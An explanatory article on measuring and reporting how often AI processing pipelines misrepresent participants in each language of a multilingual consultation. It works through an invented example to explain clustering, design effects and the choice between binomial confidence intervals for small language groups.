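# Reporting Errors by Language When Some Languages Have Few Participants

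## What a per-language error report is

A per-language error report states, for each language in a consultation or interview study, how often automated processing misstated what participants said. Public bodies, companies and research groups now collect open-ended answers from thousands of people in dozens of languages, more text than most research teams could read. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate the answers, sort them into categories and summarise them. Decision-makers usually see only the summary. If the models handle Portuguese well and Tigrinya badly, the summary may attribute views to Tigrinya speakers that they do not hold, or leave their views out, and readers would be unable to tell from the summary alone.

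Such reports are hard to produce because participants are spread unevenly across languages. A consultation may have thousands of speakers of one language and a dozen of another. Language models are trained on text, and some languages have far less of it than others, so errors are likely to be most frequent in those languages. They often also have the fewest participants, which leaves little data for measuring the errors.

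The commissioner is the body that orders a consultation or audit and will act on the report. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* recruit people through the survey platform Prolific to deliberate online for 15 to 60 minutes, and partner organisations can commission a dialogue about a specific decision they face. These commissioners have a practical interest in knowing which participants' words reached them accurately.

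### One answer on its way into the report

A processing pipeline is the chain of model steps that turns contributions into a report. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 1,058 people in the United States by text for about half an hour each, and a language model then extracted quotations and found themes. A multilingual consultation that accepts voice messages needs more steps, commonly transcription, translation, classification and summary.

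In an invented example, a regional health authority wants to move appointment booking online and asks residents what they think. A woman leaves a voice message in language S that translates as, "Booking online suits me. But my mother has no smartphone, and now she can't see the doctor."

Transcription software first turns the recording into text. In many languages a short, unstressed syllable carries the negation, and software that misses it will turn "the mother has no smartphone" into "the mother has a smartphone". The sentence is grammatical, so later steps have no basis for rejecting it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a voice survey of this kind in a promotional customer case study. Clients of an organisation called PCV speak their answers in their native language, software transcribes them, and Claude tags each transcript for sentiment, emotion and theme. The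 technology supports a broad range of languages, and speakers of any of them could presumably use the tool, but PCV's own tests confirmed accuracy only in English, Spanish, Hindi and Punjabi.

Translation comes next. Suppose that S, like Japanese, lets speakers drop the subject when the context makes it clear. The woman's last clause then has no word for "she". English requires a subject, and a translation model that supplies the wrong one will produce "now I can't see the doctor", which attributes the complaint to the wrong person.

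A classifier, here a language model instructed to sort answers into categories, then works from the English text. If it is told to assign only one category per person, it may put the message under "in favour of online booking" because of the first sentence, and the objection is not counted. Finally, a model condenses thousands of answers into a few pages. The summary has to leave most things out, so it may omit a problem that only the speakers of S raise, even if every earlier step went well.

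Checks made late in the chain can also miss earlier mistakes. A reviewer who compares the classifier's label with the English translation will mark the label correct if it fits the translation, even when the translation is wrong. To find out how often the pipeline misrepresents people, the reviewer has to compare the pipeline's final output with the original words. Checks on single steps are still useful, mainly to engineers who want to know which step to repair.

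### Errors, audits and reference readings

A fidelity error is a case in which the pipeline's output misstates or omits what a participant said, as judged by a written rule. The mistake about who cannot see the doctor counts as an error only if the rule covers who suffers the harm as well as whether a person supports the proposal. Two auditors working in different languages without a common rule could report different error rates for pipelines that perform equally well.

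An audit checks pipeline outputs against the original contributions, so it is possible only if someone has kept the originals. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, 2026) describes two studies in which participants spoke to a customised chatbot in the language of their choice. The chatbot then wrote a structured synthesis of the conversation, which participants could submit to the researchers. Gheyi did not treat these syntheses as verbatim transcripts. An auditor who had only the syntheses could check what later processing did to them, but not whether the chatbot had represented the conversation faithfully.

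For each contribution in the audit, someone must decide whether the output is an error. This judgement, called the reference reading, usually comes from a bilingual person who reads or hears the original. Bilingual readers also make mistakes, and for a language with a dozen participants the auditors may struggle to find even one reader. The simplest figure to report is the direct estimate, which is a language's error rate computed only from its audited participants.

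A per-language error report is a kind of disaggregated evaluation, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines as one that assesses and reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The paper comments on well-known earlier examples and uses systems that analyse faces as an illustration, because race, gender, age and even facial hair affect their performance. It also sets out the choices that evaluators face, such as whether to test a whole system or its components, and whether to treat different kinds of mistake as equally harmful. In a consultation, an auditor would have to decide whether inventing a view for someone is as bad as leaving out one they expressed.

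Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory from exploratory evaluations. In a confirmatory evaluation, researchers state clear hypotheses and design the test to give conclusive evidence about a disparity. Barocas and colleagues argue that this is most feasible with few groups and few other factors that could affect performance. Exploratory evaluations allow more freedom in design and do not aim for conclusive evidence, though they can guide a later confirmatory evaluation. Barocas and colleagues classify most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

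An audit of thirty languages is a poor fit for the conditions of a confirmatory evaluation. There are many groups, and their members differ in more than language. Speakers of S may be older than the other participants, or may have left voice messages over poor connections while others typed, so a high error rate in S could come from the recordings. Most per-language reports therefore seem best read as exploratory, at least for their smallest languages, unless the auditors said in advance which language they suspected had a high error rate and gathered enough evidence to test that suspicion.

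### A study in 70 languages

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic believes it is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct a conversational interview.

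Anthropic describes the tool as working in three stages. Researchers set the questions and goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers finalise it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. In the analysis stage, the tool identifies themes and picks out quotations, while researchers validate and interpret the findings. If Claude asks weaker follow-up questions in some languages, participants interviewed in those languages will give thinner answers. An audit of fidelity errors cannot detect this problem, because a pipeline could represent the thin answers without error.

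Claude-based classifiers sorted the interviews on several dimensions. Each person received one primary category for what they wanted from AI. An interview could receive several labels for concerns, and respondents voiced 2.3 distinct concerns on average. A classifier also rated each transcript's overall sentiment towards AI from 1 to 7. *Compacting*, a newsletter essay by benn about the study, reports that Anthropic began with 112,846 interviews and, before this classification, discarded about 32,000 of them, more than a quarter, as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". If a filter like this wrongly removes people because terse answers in their language look careless, an audit limited to the remaining records will miss them.

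The study's main page breaks results down by region, country and job category. The regional groups range from about 23,000 people in North America to about 1,000 in North Africa. Central Asia's count appears as "~0,000", presumably a few hundred people rounded to the nearest thousand, but its rate of negative sentiment is still given as 31.1%. Region is a poor substitute for language because the roughly 5,000 respondents in South Asia, for example, could have answered in English, Hindi, Bengali or Tamil, and the pipeline may not have handled these equally well.

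In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents expressed no concern about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic offers several explanations for the more positive mood in lower-income countries, including that AI is less present in working life there and that the people who use it there may be enthusiastic early adopters. A classifier that missed concerns in certain languages would produce the same kind of gap. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and many African respondents may well have answered in English or French, but only error rates by language could rule it out.

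benn quotes the study's methods as describing "a suite of hand-validated Claude-powered classifiers". Hand validation supports a claim about a language only to the extent that the checked sample included that language. A random sample of 1,000 of the 80,508 transcripts would include, on average, about one from a language with 80 participants.

In a different study, from June 2025, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters. They agreed 93.9% of the time for a screener that identified content creation, 89.8% for pushback in conversations and 84.3% for the type of emotional conversation. Because agreement varies this much by task, an auditor who compares languages must hold the task constant. Otherwise, if speakers of one language raise harder subjects, the model will seem to handle that language badly. Anthropic also tested a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews, and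 it was right 92.4% of the time. Those reviews are in English, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works in Punjabi.

Errors of omission are especially easy to overlook in work like this. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used classifiers to infer people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from the December interviews, and warns that these inferences could be wrong. The classifiers recorded no clear indication about productivity for 42% of respondents. Most of those people may not have mentioned it, since nobody had asked them directly. But the resulting data don't distinguish someone who said nothing about productivity from someone whose remark the classifier missed, so a reader would have to go back to the interview to tell them apart.

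### The invented consultation, and why one overall rate is not enough

The health authority's consultation, which is the worked example from here on, is invented, as are all its figures. It has 6,000 participants in 30 languages. Twenty languages have 12 participants each, or 240 in total, and the other ten share the remaining 5,760. Auditors compared the pipeline's output with the original contributions and counted at most one error per person. Their findings for four of the languages follow.

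| Language | Participants audited | Errors found | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| M | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| S | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| T | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The auditors checked every participant in S and T. With 12 people, a single error moves the rate by 8.3 percentage points, and both rates are highly uncertain, so they don't establish that the pipeline fails in S and works in T.

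The health authority might prefer to avoid the problem and ask for one error rate covering everyone. In a participant-weighted total, each language counts in proportion to its number of participants:

overall rate = sum over all languages of (participants in the language ÷ all participants) × (error rate in the language)

Language S has a weight of 12 ÷ 6,000, or 0.2%, so if its error rate went from zero to 100%, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the pipeline makes errors for 5% of the people in the ten larger languages (288 people) and for nobody in the twenty small ones. The overall rate is then 4.8%. If every record in S were wrong, it would be 5.0%. Few readers would notice the change, and both figures round to 5%.

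The overall rate measures how likely the pipeline is to misrepresent a participant picked at random from the whole consultation. An authority that wants only the share of all residents in favour of online booking may need little more. But the authority also has to decide, for instance, whether to keep a telephone line open for speakers of S, and the other 5,988 participants are mostly irrelevant to that decision. The overall rate would also give little warning of a wider failure. If the pipeline got every record wrong in all twenty small languages, the total would reach 8.8%, less than a percentage point above the rate that the auditors found in M alone. An authority that accepts any overall rate below 10% would accept these results, even though two thirds of the languages in its consultation were entirely misreported.

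## What is counted, and whom the rate describes

The auditors found errors for 3 of the 12 people who answered in language S, a rate of 25%. Counting statements, or outputs from repeated runs of the pipeline, instead of people could give a very different rate from the same recordings. Readers also need to know whether "25% in S" describes those 12 people or everyone in the region who speaks S, because the audit supports the claim about the 12 far better.

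### Participants and statements

Suppose each of the 12 speakers of S made eight statements, 96 in all, and the pipeline misstated ten of them: four from a woman with a poor phone connection and three from each of two other people. The error rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%, per participant and 10 out of 96, or 10.4%, per statement, and both are correct. An authority that wants to know how many people had part of their message distorted needs the participant rate, while an analyst counting how often residents mentioned smartphones would find the statement rate more useful.

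The participant rate also depends on how much people say. If the pipeline has a 5% chance of misstating each statement, independently of the others, a person who makes one statement has a 5% chance of at least one error, and a person who makes eight has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸). A language whose speakers gave long answers would look worse than one whose speakers were brief, even if the pipeline handled every statement equally well. An auditor who compares languages by participant rate should report how many statements people made, or compare people who said similar amounts.

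Statements from the same person tend to go wrong together, because they share an accent, a dialect, a microphone and often a subject. An auditor who has seen the pipeline fail on the woman's first statement will expect more failures in the rest, so her other seven statements add less information than statements from seven new people would. Survey statisticians call this clustering. They measure its cost with the design effect, which Kish set out in a 1965 textbook:

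design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of statements per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in errors that lies between people rather than between statements by the same person. If ρ is 0, errors occur independently across statements. If ρ is 1, the pipeline gets either all of a person's statements right or all of them wrong.

The ten errors in S give a ρ of about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 96 statements therefore carry about as much information as 96 ÷ 3.1, or 31, statements from 31 different people. The standard error, roughly how far estimates from repeated samples typically fall from the true rate, is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For the statement rate in S, it rises from about 3 percentage points to 5.5. Longer interviews would help only a little, because the effective number of statements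 from 12 people could never exceed 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40, however many they made.

A ρ of 0.3 is close to the 0.258 measured in *Who Gets Named* (2026), where language models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Because answers to the same prompt were correlated, the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The clusters in that study were prompts, and the correlation may well be different when the clusters are people.

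Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each and computed ranges meant to contain a classifier's true performance 95% of the time. Ranges that ignored clustering contained it only about 65% of the time, even though ρ was just 0.11. Anglin also considered an analyst who can label only 400 texts when ρ is 0.1. The range extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate with ten texts from each of 40 people, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

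Researchers began applying these ideas to language model evaluation fairly late. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The usual formula adds up the squared deviation of each score from the average. The clustered version also adds the product of the deviations for every pair of scores in the same cluster. If errors occur together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

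One of Miller's examples was MGSM, a test of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each given in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A problem that is hard for a model in one language is often hard for it in the others. When Miller treated each problem as a cluster, the standard error rose from 0.86% to 1.62%, which implies that the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Later software, including the Python library *evalci* (2026), does such calculations.

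However, clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Language S has 12 clusters, only three of which contain any errors, so even the estimate of ρ is very rough. The health authority's auditors avoided the problem by counting at most one error per person. This discards some detail but leaves 12 outcomes from 12 people, with no correlation to estimate.

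### Running the pipeline again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same recordings can produce different errors. If the auditors ran the pipeline ten times on the 12 speakers of S, they would have 120 outputs to check, but the sample would still be 12 speakers.

Miller shows why this is a mistake by splitting the uncertainty in two. Applied to an audit in which the pipeline processes each of n people K times, the formula is:

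variance of the error rate = (variation between people + run-to-run variation ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs shrink only the run-to-run part of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the test. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test or, in an audit, which people took part.

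*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers the case where the randomness is turned down until every run gives the same output. Ten runs on S would then yield 30 errors in 120 outputs, and a hundred runs would yield 300 in 1,200. The rate would stay at 25% and the auditors would learn nothing from the extra runs, but a formula that treats every output as independent would reduce the standard error from 12.5 percentage points for one run to 1.25 for a hundred.

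Real models can come close to this extreme. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Where correct and incorrect answers were about equally common, ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models were fairly small and the task was unlike summarising an interview, so the exact figures may not apply to a consultation. But a model that misreads a message once will probably misread it again.

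Reruns can still help explain an error. If the pipeline misstates the woman's message in all ten runs, an engineer can look for a fixed cause, such as a word missing from the transcription software's vocabulary. If it does so in only one of the ten, the error was partly due to chance. To determine whom the health authority's report misrepresented, the auditors should check the run the authority read, because a new run might misrepresent a different three people. Reruns also can't show how the pipeline would handle a speaker of S whose voice it has never received.

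### These 12 people, or speakers of S in general

The authority's report misrepresented three of the 12 speakers of S, assuming that bilingual readers checked all 12 records and made no mistakes themselves. This count has no sampling error because the auditors left nobody out. A range around it would wrongly suggest that the true number might be one or six.

It is much harder to say how the pipeline treats speakers of S in general, because the 12 participants are a small sample of them. If the pipeline misrepresents exactly a quarter of all speakers and the authority recruits another 12 at random, the new group would include exactly three misrepresented people only about 26% of the time. It would include one or none about 16% of the time, and five or more about as often.

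A single formula covers both cases. If p is the true error rate, n the number of people checked and N the number in the population of interest, then for a random sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

The second square root is the finite population correction. If the population is the 12 participants and the auditors check all of them, N equals n and the standard error is zero. If they check six of the 12, the correction is √(6 ÷ 11), or 0.74, so the standard error is about a quarter smaller than without it. If the population is the region's 40,000 speakers of S and the auditors check all 12 participants, the correction is almost exactly 1, and with p at 25% the standard error is 12.5 percentage points. That figure is only a rough guide, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on such standard errors with fewer than a few hundred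 data points.

The best case for counting only the 12 is that the authority owes something to the people who took part in its consultation. The authority read something different from what three of them had said. It can correct those three records before it decides anything, whatever the pipeline would have done with other people's messages. Anglin makes a related point that a classifier's fit to the quirks of the people in a collection is not a defect if nobody will apply it to texts from outside that collection.

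The best argument for the general reading is that most decisions about a pipeline concern people it has not yet processed. An authority that drops the tool for S, pays for human translators or uses the same tool next year is acting on a belief about future speakers. Comparisons between languages are usually about future speakers too. Few readers would care that "the pipeline is worse at S than at A" if they thought another dozen speakers could easily reverse the result, even though the sentence sounds like a description of the audit.

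The same ambiguity affects tests of language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the estimate of generalised accuracy.

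A per-language report can describe both the participants and the language if it keeps the two claims separate. "The error rate for S is 25%" needs an interval because most readers will take it as a claim about the language, but "The report misrepresented 3 of the 12 participants who used S" does not. For language T, the audit shows that the authority's report misrepresented none of the 12 participants, but not whether the pipeline works well in T.

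### Who took part

The standard error formula assumes that the 12 people are a random sample of the speakers of S, which they almost certainly aren't. People who hear about a public consultation and answer it online may be more urban, more educated or more fluent in the region's main language than other speakers.

Suppose that ten of the 12 are bilingual and speak a standard variety of S that the pipeline handles fairly well, misrepresenting two of them. The other two speak only S, in a rural dialect, and the pipeline misrepresents one of them. The overall error rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. If the rates for each group held generally, and only 30% of all speakers were bilingual, the rate for the whole language would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50%, or 41%. Recruiting another thousand people through the same website would make the estimate much more precise, but it would stay at about 25% and would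 still be wrong for the language as a whole.

An auditor who knows the population shares can reweight the results, as in this calculation, but two people then account for 70% of the weight. Reweighting also works only for characteristics that someone recorded. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, for example if bilingual speakers mix languages in a way that confuses the transcription software.

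Selection is harder to correct when it depends on the pipeline's own performance. For example, the consultation form might show people a transcript of their voice message and ask them to confirm it. Of 20 speakers of T who start the form, eight might give up because the transcript is nonsense, while the pipeline handles the other 12 perfectly. The audit would then find no errors in 12 records, although the software failed 40% of the people who tried to use it.

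Anthropic's study in 70 languages had a milder form of this problem because it invited people with Claude.ai accounts. Anthropic cautions that the respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. People whose language Claude handles badly are presumably less likely to be among them.

The study's page also named the wrong population at first. It originally stated, "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively". On 19 March 2026, the day after the publication date, Anthropic changed this to "Globally, 67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment toward AI", to describe the method more precisely. The percentage stayed the same, but the sentence now describes the people interviewed instead of people worldwide. The new wording also makes it clearer that the study measured sentiment in transcripts, as rated by a classifier. Anthropic did not change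 the next sentence, which still contrasts how "people" in South America, Africa and much of Asia view AI with the views of those in Europe and the United States. The same mistake is easy to make in a per-language report, by writing "speakers of S" to mean "participants who used S".

### Why equal error rates do not prove fairness

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines what results broken down by group can establish. It covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone has public health insurance, and uses causal diagrams to represent how groups differ and how people enter the data. It also reports simulations and tests of its methods on US census data.

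Pfohl and colleagues show that if entry into the data depends only on a person's group, the best possible model for each group in the observed data is also right for that group in the full population. If entry also depends on the outcome, this is no longer guaranteed, and a model's scores can mean the same thing for every group in the data but not in the population. Evaluators can't detect this from the selected data alone, so Pfohl and colleagues argue that they need to state what they assume about how selection worked. The theorems don't apply directly to consultation pipelines, which are not prediction models of this kind. But the eight people who abandoned the form in T create a similar problem. The audit can't reveal them, so a low error rate in T means little without some assumption about who left.

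Unequal error rates can also arise without selection bias. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose the pipeline makes errors for 4% of people who type and 20% of those who leave voice messages, whatever their language. A language with half its speakers typing and half leaving voice messages will have an error rate of 12%, while one whose speakers all type will have a rate of 4%.

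Equal rates can be just as misleading. Suppose the speakers of a third language all type, and the pipeline makes errors for 12% of them. Their rate matches that of the evenly split language, but the pipeline makes errors on their typed messages three times as often as on other people's.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the raw comparison with a weighted one that balances a relevant characteristic, such as whether people type or speak, across groups. The weighted comparison would reveal the problem in the third language, but a pipeline that handled voice messages terribly in every language would still pass. If many speakers of S can't write the language and have to leave voice messages, they bear most of those errors, and the weighted comparison won't show this.

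Pfohl and colleagues also hold that fairness depends on how a system's use affects people, which error rates alone do not measure. Two languages might each have an error rate of 10%. If one language's errors are wrong ages and the other's are missing objections to online booking, only the second group of speakers is likely to lose its telephone line.

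## How uncertain a rate from a dozen people is

The range around the 25% error rate for S is wide because only 12 people took part, and its limits depend on how the auditor calculates them. The method in most textbooks gives a range of zero width for language T, where the auditors found no errors. The calculations below treat the participants as a random sample of speakers with one independent outcome each, so they do not account for clustering or the selection problems described above.

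### What the 95% refers to

A confidence interval is a range that an auditor computes from a sample by a fixed rule. If the authority could repeat its consultation many times, each time with 12 new speakers of S drawn at random, 95% of the ranges computed by a 95% rule would contain the true error rate. The 95% describes the rule over many repetitions. A single range, such as 8.9% to 53.2%, either contains the true rate or does not, and the rule gives no probability that it does.

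Most readers want that probability, and a credible interval gives it. To calculate one, the auditor first chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible error rates before seeing any results. The auditor then updates the prior with the audit's results to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior's probability. A different prior will give a different interval for the same 12 people.

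*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* points out that people often misread confidence intervals as credible intervals. This does little harm for language A, with 400 participants, because the two intervals almost coincide. For T, their upper limits can differ by about six percentage points.

Statisticians compare interval methods by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. A method for computing 95% intervals may have much lower coverage in small samples. Coverage is also a fair test of credible intervals, although they are not defined in terms of repeated samples.

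### The textbook interval

Score each participant 1 if the pipeline made an error and 0 if it did not. If the true error rate is p, one person's score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. Its square root is the standard error given earlier. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The observed rate, p̂, will therefore fall within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time, and whenever it does, p is also within 1.96 standard errors of p̂. The auditor doesn't know p, so the last step is to use p̂ in its place:

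textbook interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. For S it is 25% ± 1.96 × 12.5 percentage points, or 0.5% to 49.5%. For T, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Twelve people are too few to show that the pipeline never misrepresents a speaker of T, as this interval implies. If the true rate were 10%, an audit of 12 people would still find no errors 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

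The problem comes from using p̂ in place of p in the standard error. A sample with too few errors gives both a rate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is narrowest when it would have to be wide to include p. The formula can also give impossible limits. One error among 12 people yields an interval from −7.3% to 24.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives a formula for when this happens, and for 12 people the lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is above zero but below 24.2%.

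### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but doesn't substitute p̂ for p. The auditor goes through every possible true rate, computes the standard error which that rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For T, the observed rate is zero, so the auditor keeps every p for which

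p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 12)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 3.84 × (1 − p) ÷ 12, and so p ≤ 3.84 ÷ 15.84, or 24.2%. For x errors among n people, with z = 1.96, the same steps lead to a quadratic equation with the solution:

Wilson interval = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(x(n − x) ÷ n + z²/4)

For S, the centre is 4.92 ÷ 15.84, or 31.1%, and the range extends 22.2 points on either side. The centre is above the observed 25% because the formula in effect adds nearly two errors and nearly two correct outcomes to the data, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. In 1998, Agresti and Coull proposed a simplified version that adds exactly two of each and then applies the textbook formula. This version gives 8.5% to 54.0% for S, close to Wilson's result, but its lower limit for T is −3.7%.

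The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its limits solve two equations:

lower limit: the p at which the probability of x or more errors is 2.5%

upper limit: the p at which the probability of x or fewer errors is 2.5%

When there are no errors, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit for T solves (1 − p)¹² = 0.025, which gives 26.5%. The coverage of this interval is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and usually well above 95% in small samples, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

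The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval. Its prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, which puts somewhat more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than on those in the middle. After x errors among n people, the posterior is:

Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½)

The auditor sets the lower limit at the point with 2.5% of the posterior probability below it and the upper limit at the point with 2.5% above it. If there were no errors, the lower limit is set to zero by convention. The limits have no simple formula, but any statistics package will compute them. The four methods give the following results for the four languages.

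| Language | Errors | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 400 | 2.9–7.1% | 3.3–7.6% | 3.1–7.6% | 3.2–7.5% |
| M | 8 of 100 | 2.7–13.3% | 4.1–15.0% | 3.5–15.2% | 3.9–14.5% |
| S | 3 of 12 | 0.5–49.5% | 8.9–53.2% | 5.5–57.2% | 7.6–52.9% |
| T | 0 of 12 | 0–0% | 0–24.2% | 0–26.5% | 0–18.5% |

Clopper-Pearson suits an auditor who must guarantee the stated confidence, for example because a supplier will dispute the findings. Wilson is the most practical general choice, since anyone can check it with a calculator and it doesn't require the auditor to justify a prior. The best argument for Jeffreys is that it lets the auditor tell most readers what they want to know, that the true rate lies in the range with 95% probability, given the prior.

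That last condition matters when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand. For T, this gives a range of 0.2% to 24.7% instead of 0% to 18.5%. The probability that the true rate in T exceeds 10% is about 11% with the Jeffreys prior and 25% with the uniform one. Neither prior is obviously wrong, and with only 12 people the choice between them matters. An auditor could also build a prior from the results in other languages, and a later section discusses the questions this raises.

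Even so, all three methods give S a range at least 44 percentage points wide. Wilson's range for S starts at 8.9%, above the top of the range for A, but the Clopper-Pearson ranges for the two languages overlap. An auditor who chose the method after seeing the results could make the contrast between S and A look stronger or weaker, so it is better to choose in advance. Each range also applies to one language alone, and ranges meant to hold for all thirty languages at once have to be wider.

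### When the auditors find no errors

Zero errors is a common result for a small language, and there is a shortcut for it that needs no software. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small:

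upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For T it gives 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, while the exact solution is 22.1%. The approximation improves quickly as the number of people grows, and for 100 people it gives 3% against an exact 2.95%. Because the rule puts the whole 5% on one side, its exact upper limit for T, 22.1%, is below the Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 26.5%.

The rule also shows how much evidence it takes to call a pipeline good. To put the upper limit below 5%, the error rate found in A, the auditors would need to find no errors among 59 speakers of T.

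Some analysts use the bootstrap because it seems to avoid distributional assumptions. In the ordinary version, a computer draws 12 people with replacement from the 12 in the audit, so some people may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the error rate in this new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. But in T, everyone in the audit has a score of zero, so every new sample also has an error rate of zero, and the interval is again 0% to 0%. Drawing more samples would not help, because the bootstrap only reuses outcomes already observed.

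The bootstrap gives a range of 0% to 50% for S. The lower limit is impossible, since a pipeline with a true error rate of 0% could not have misrepresented three people. The limit is 0% because about 3% of the resamples contain none of those three.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

With 12 people, there are only 13 possible results, from 0 to 12 errors, so coverage can be calculated exactly. For a given true rate, coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the results whose intervals contain that rate.

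| True error rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 71.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 25% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

If the pipeline's true error rate for a language is 5%, the textbook interval misses it more than half the time, almost always because the sample contains no errors and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. The Wilson interval's coverage isn't exactly 95% either, and is somewhat too low when the true rate is 25%. No fixed rule can reach exactly 95% for every true rate, because the number of errors is always a whole number.

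Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, made exact calculations of this kind over many sample sizes and true rates. They found that the textbook interval's coverage is erratic even in samples most people would consider large. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 people, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 20%, it is closer to 95% with 30 people than with 98 people. With 100 people, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

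Their most extreme example has a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591 people, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the interval for a sample with exactly one error has an upper limit just above 0.5% at 591 people and just below 0.5% at 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, and at 592 their intervals no longer include the true rate.

Textbooks usually attach a condition to the formula, such as that the expected numbers of errors and non-errors both be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. A sample of 40 with a true rate of 50% easily meets both thresholds, with 20 expected errors and 20 expected non-errors, but coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they recommend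 Agresti-Coull, because it performs very similarly to those two and is the simplest. In a theoretical sequel, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, the same statisticians again found the textbook interval's coverage persistently poor.

Two more recent studies tested the methods on simulated evaluations of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova drew 100 true accuracy rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times. The textbook interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size.

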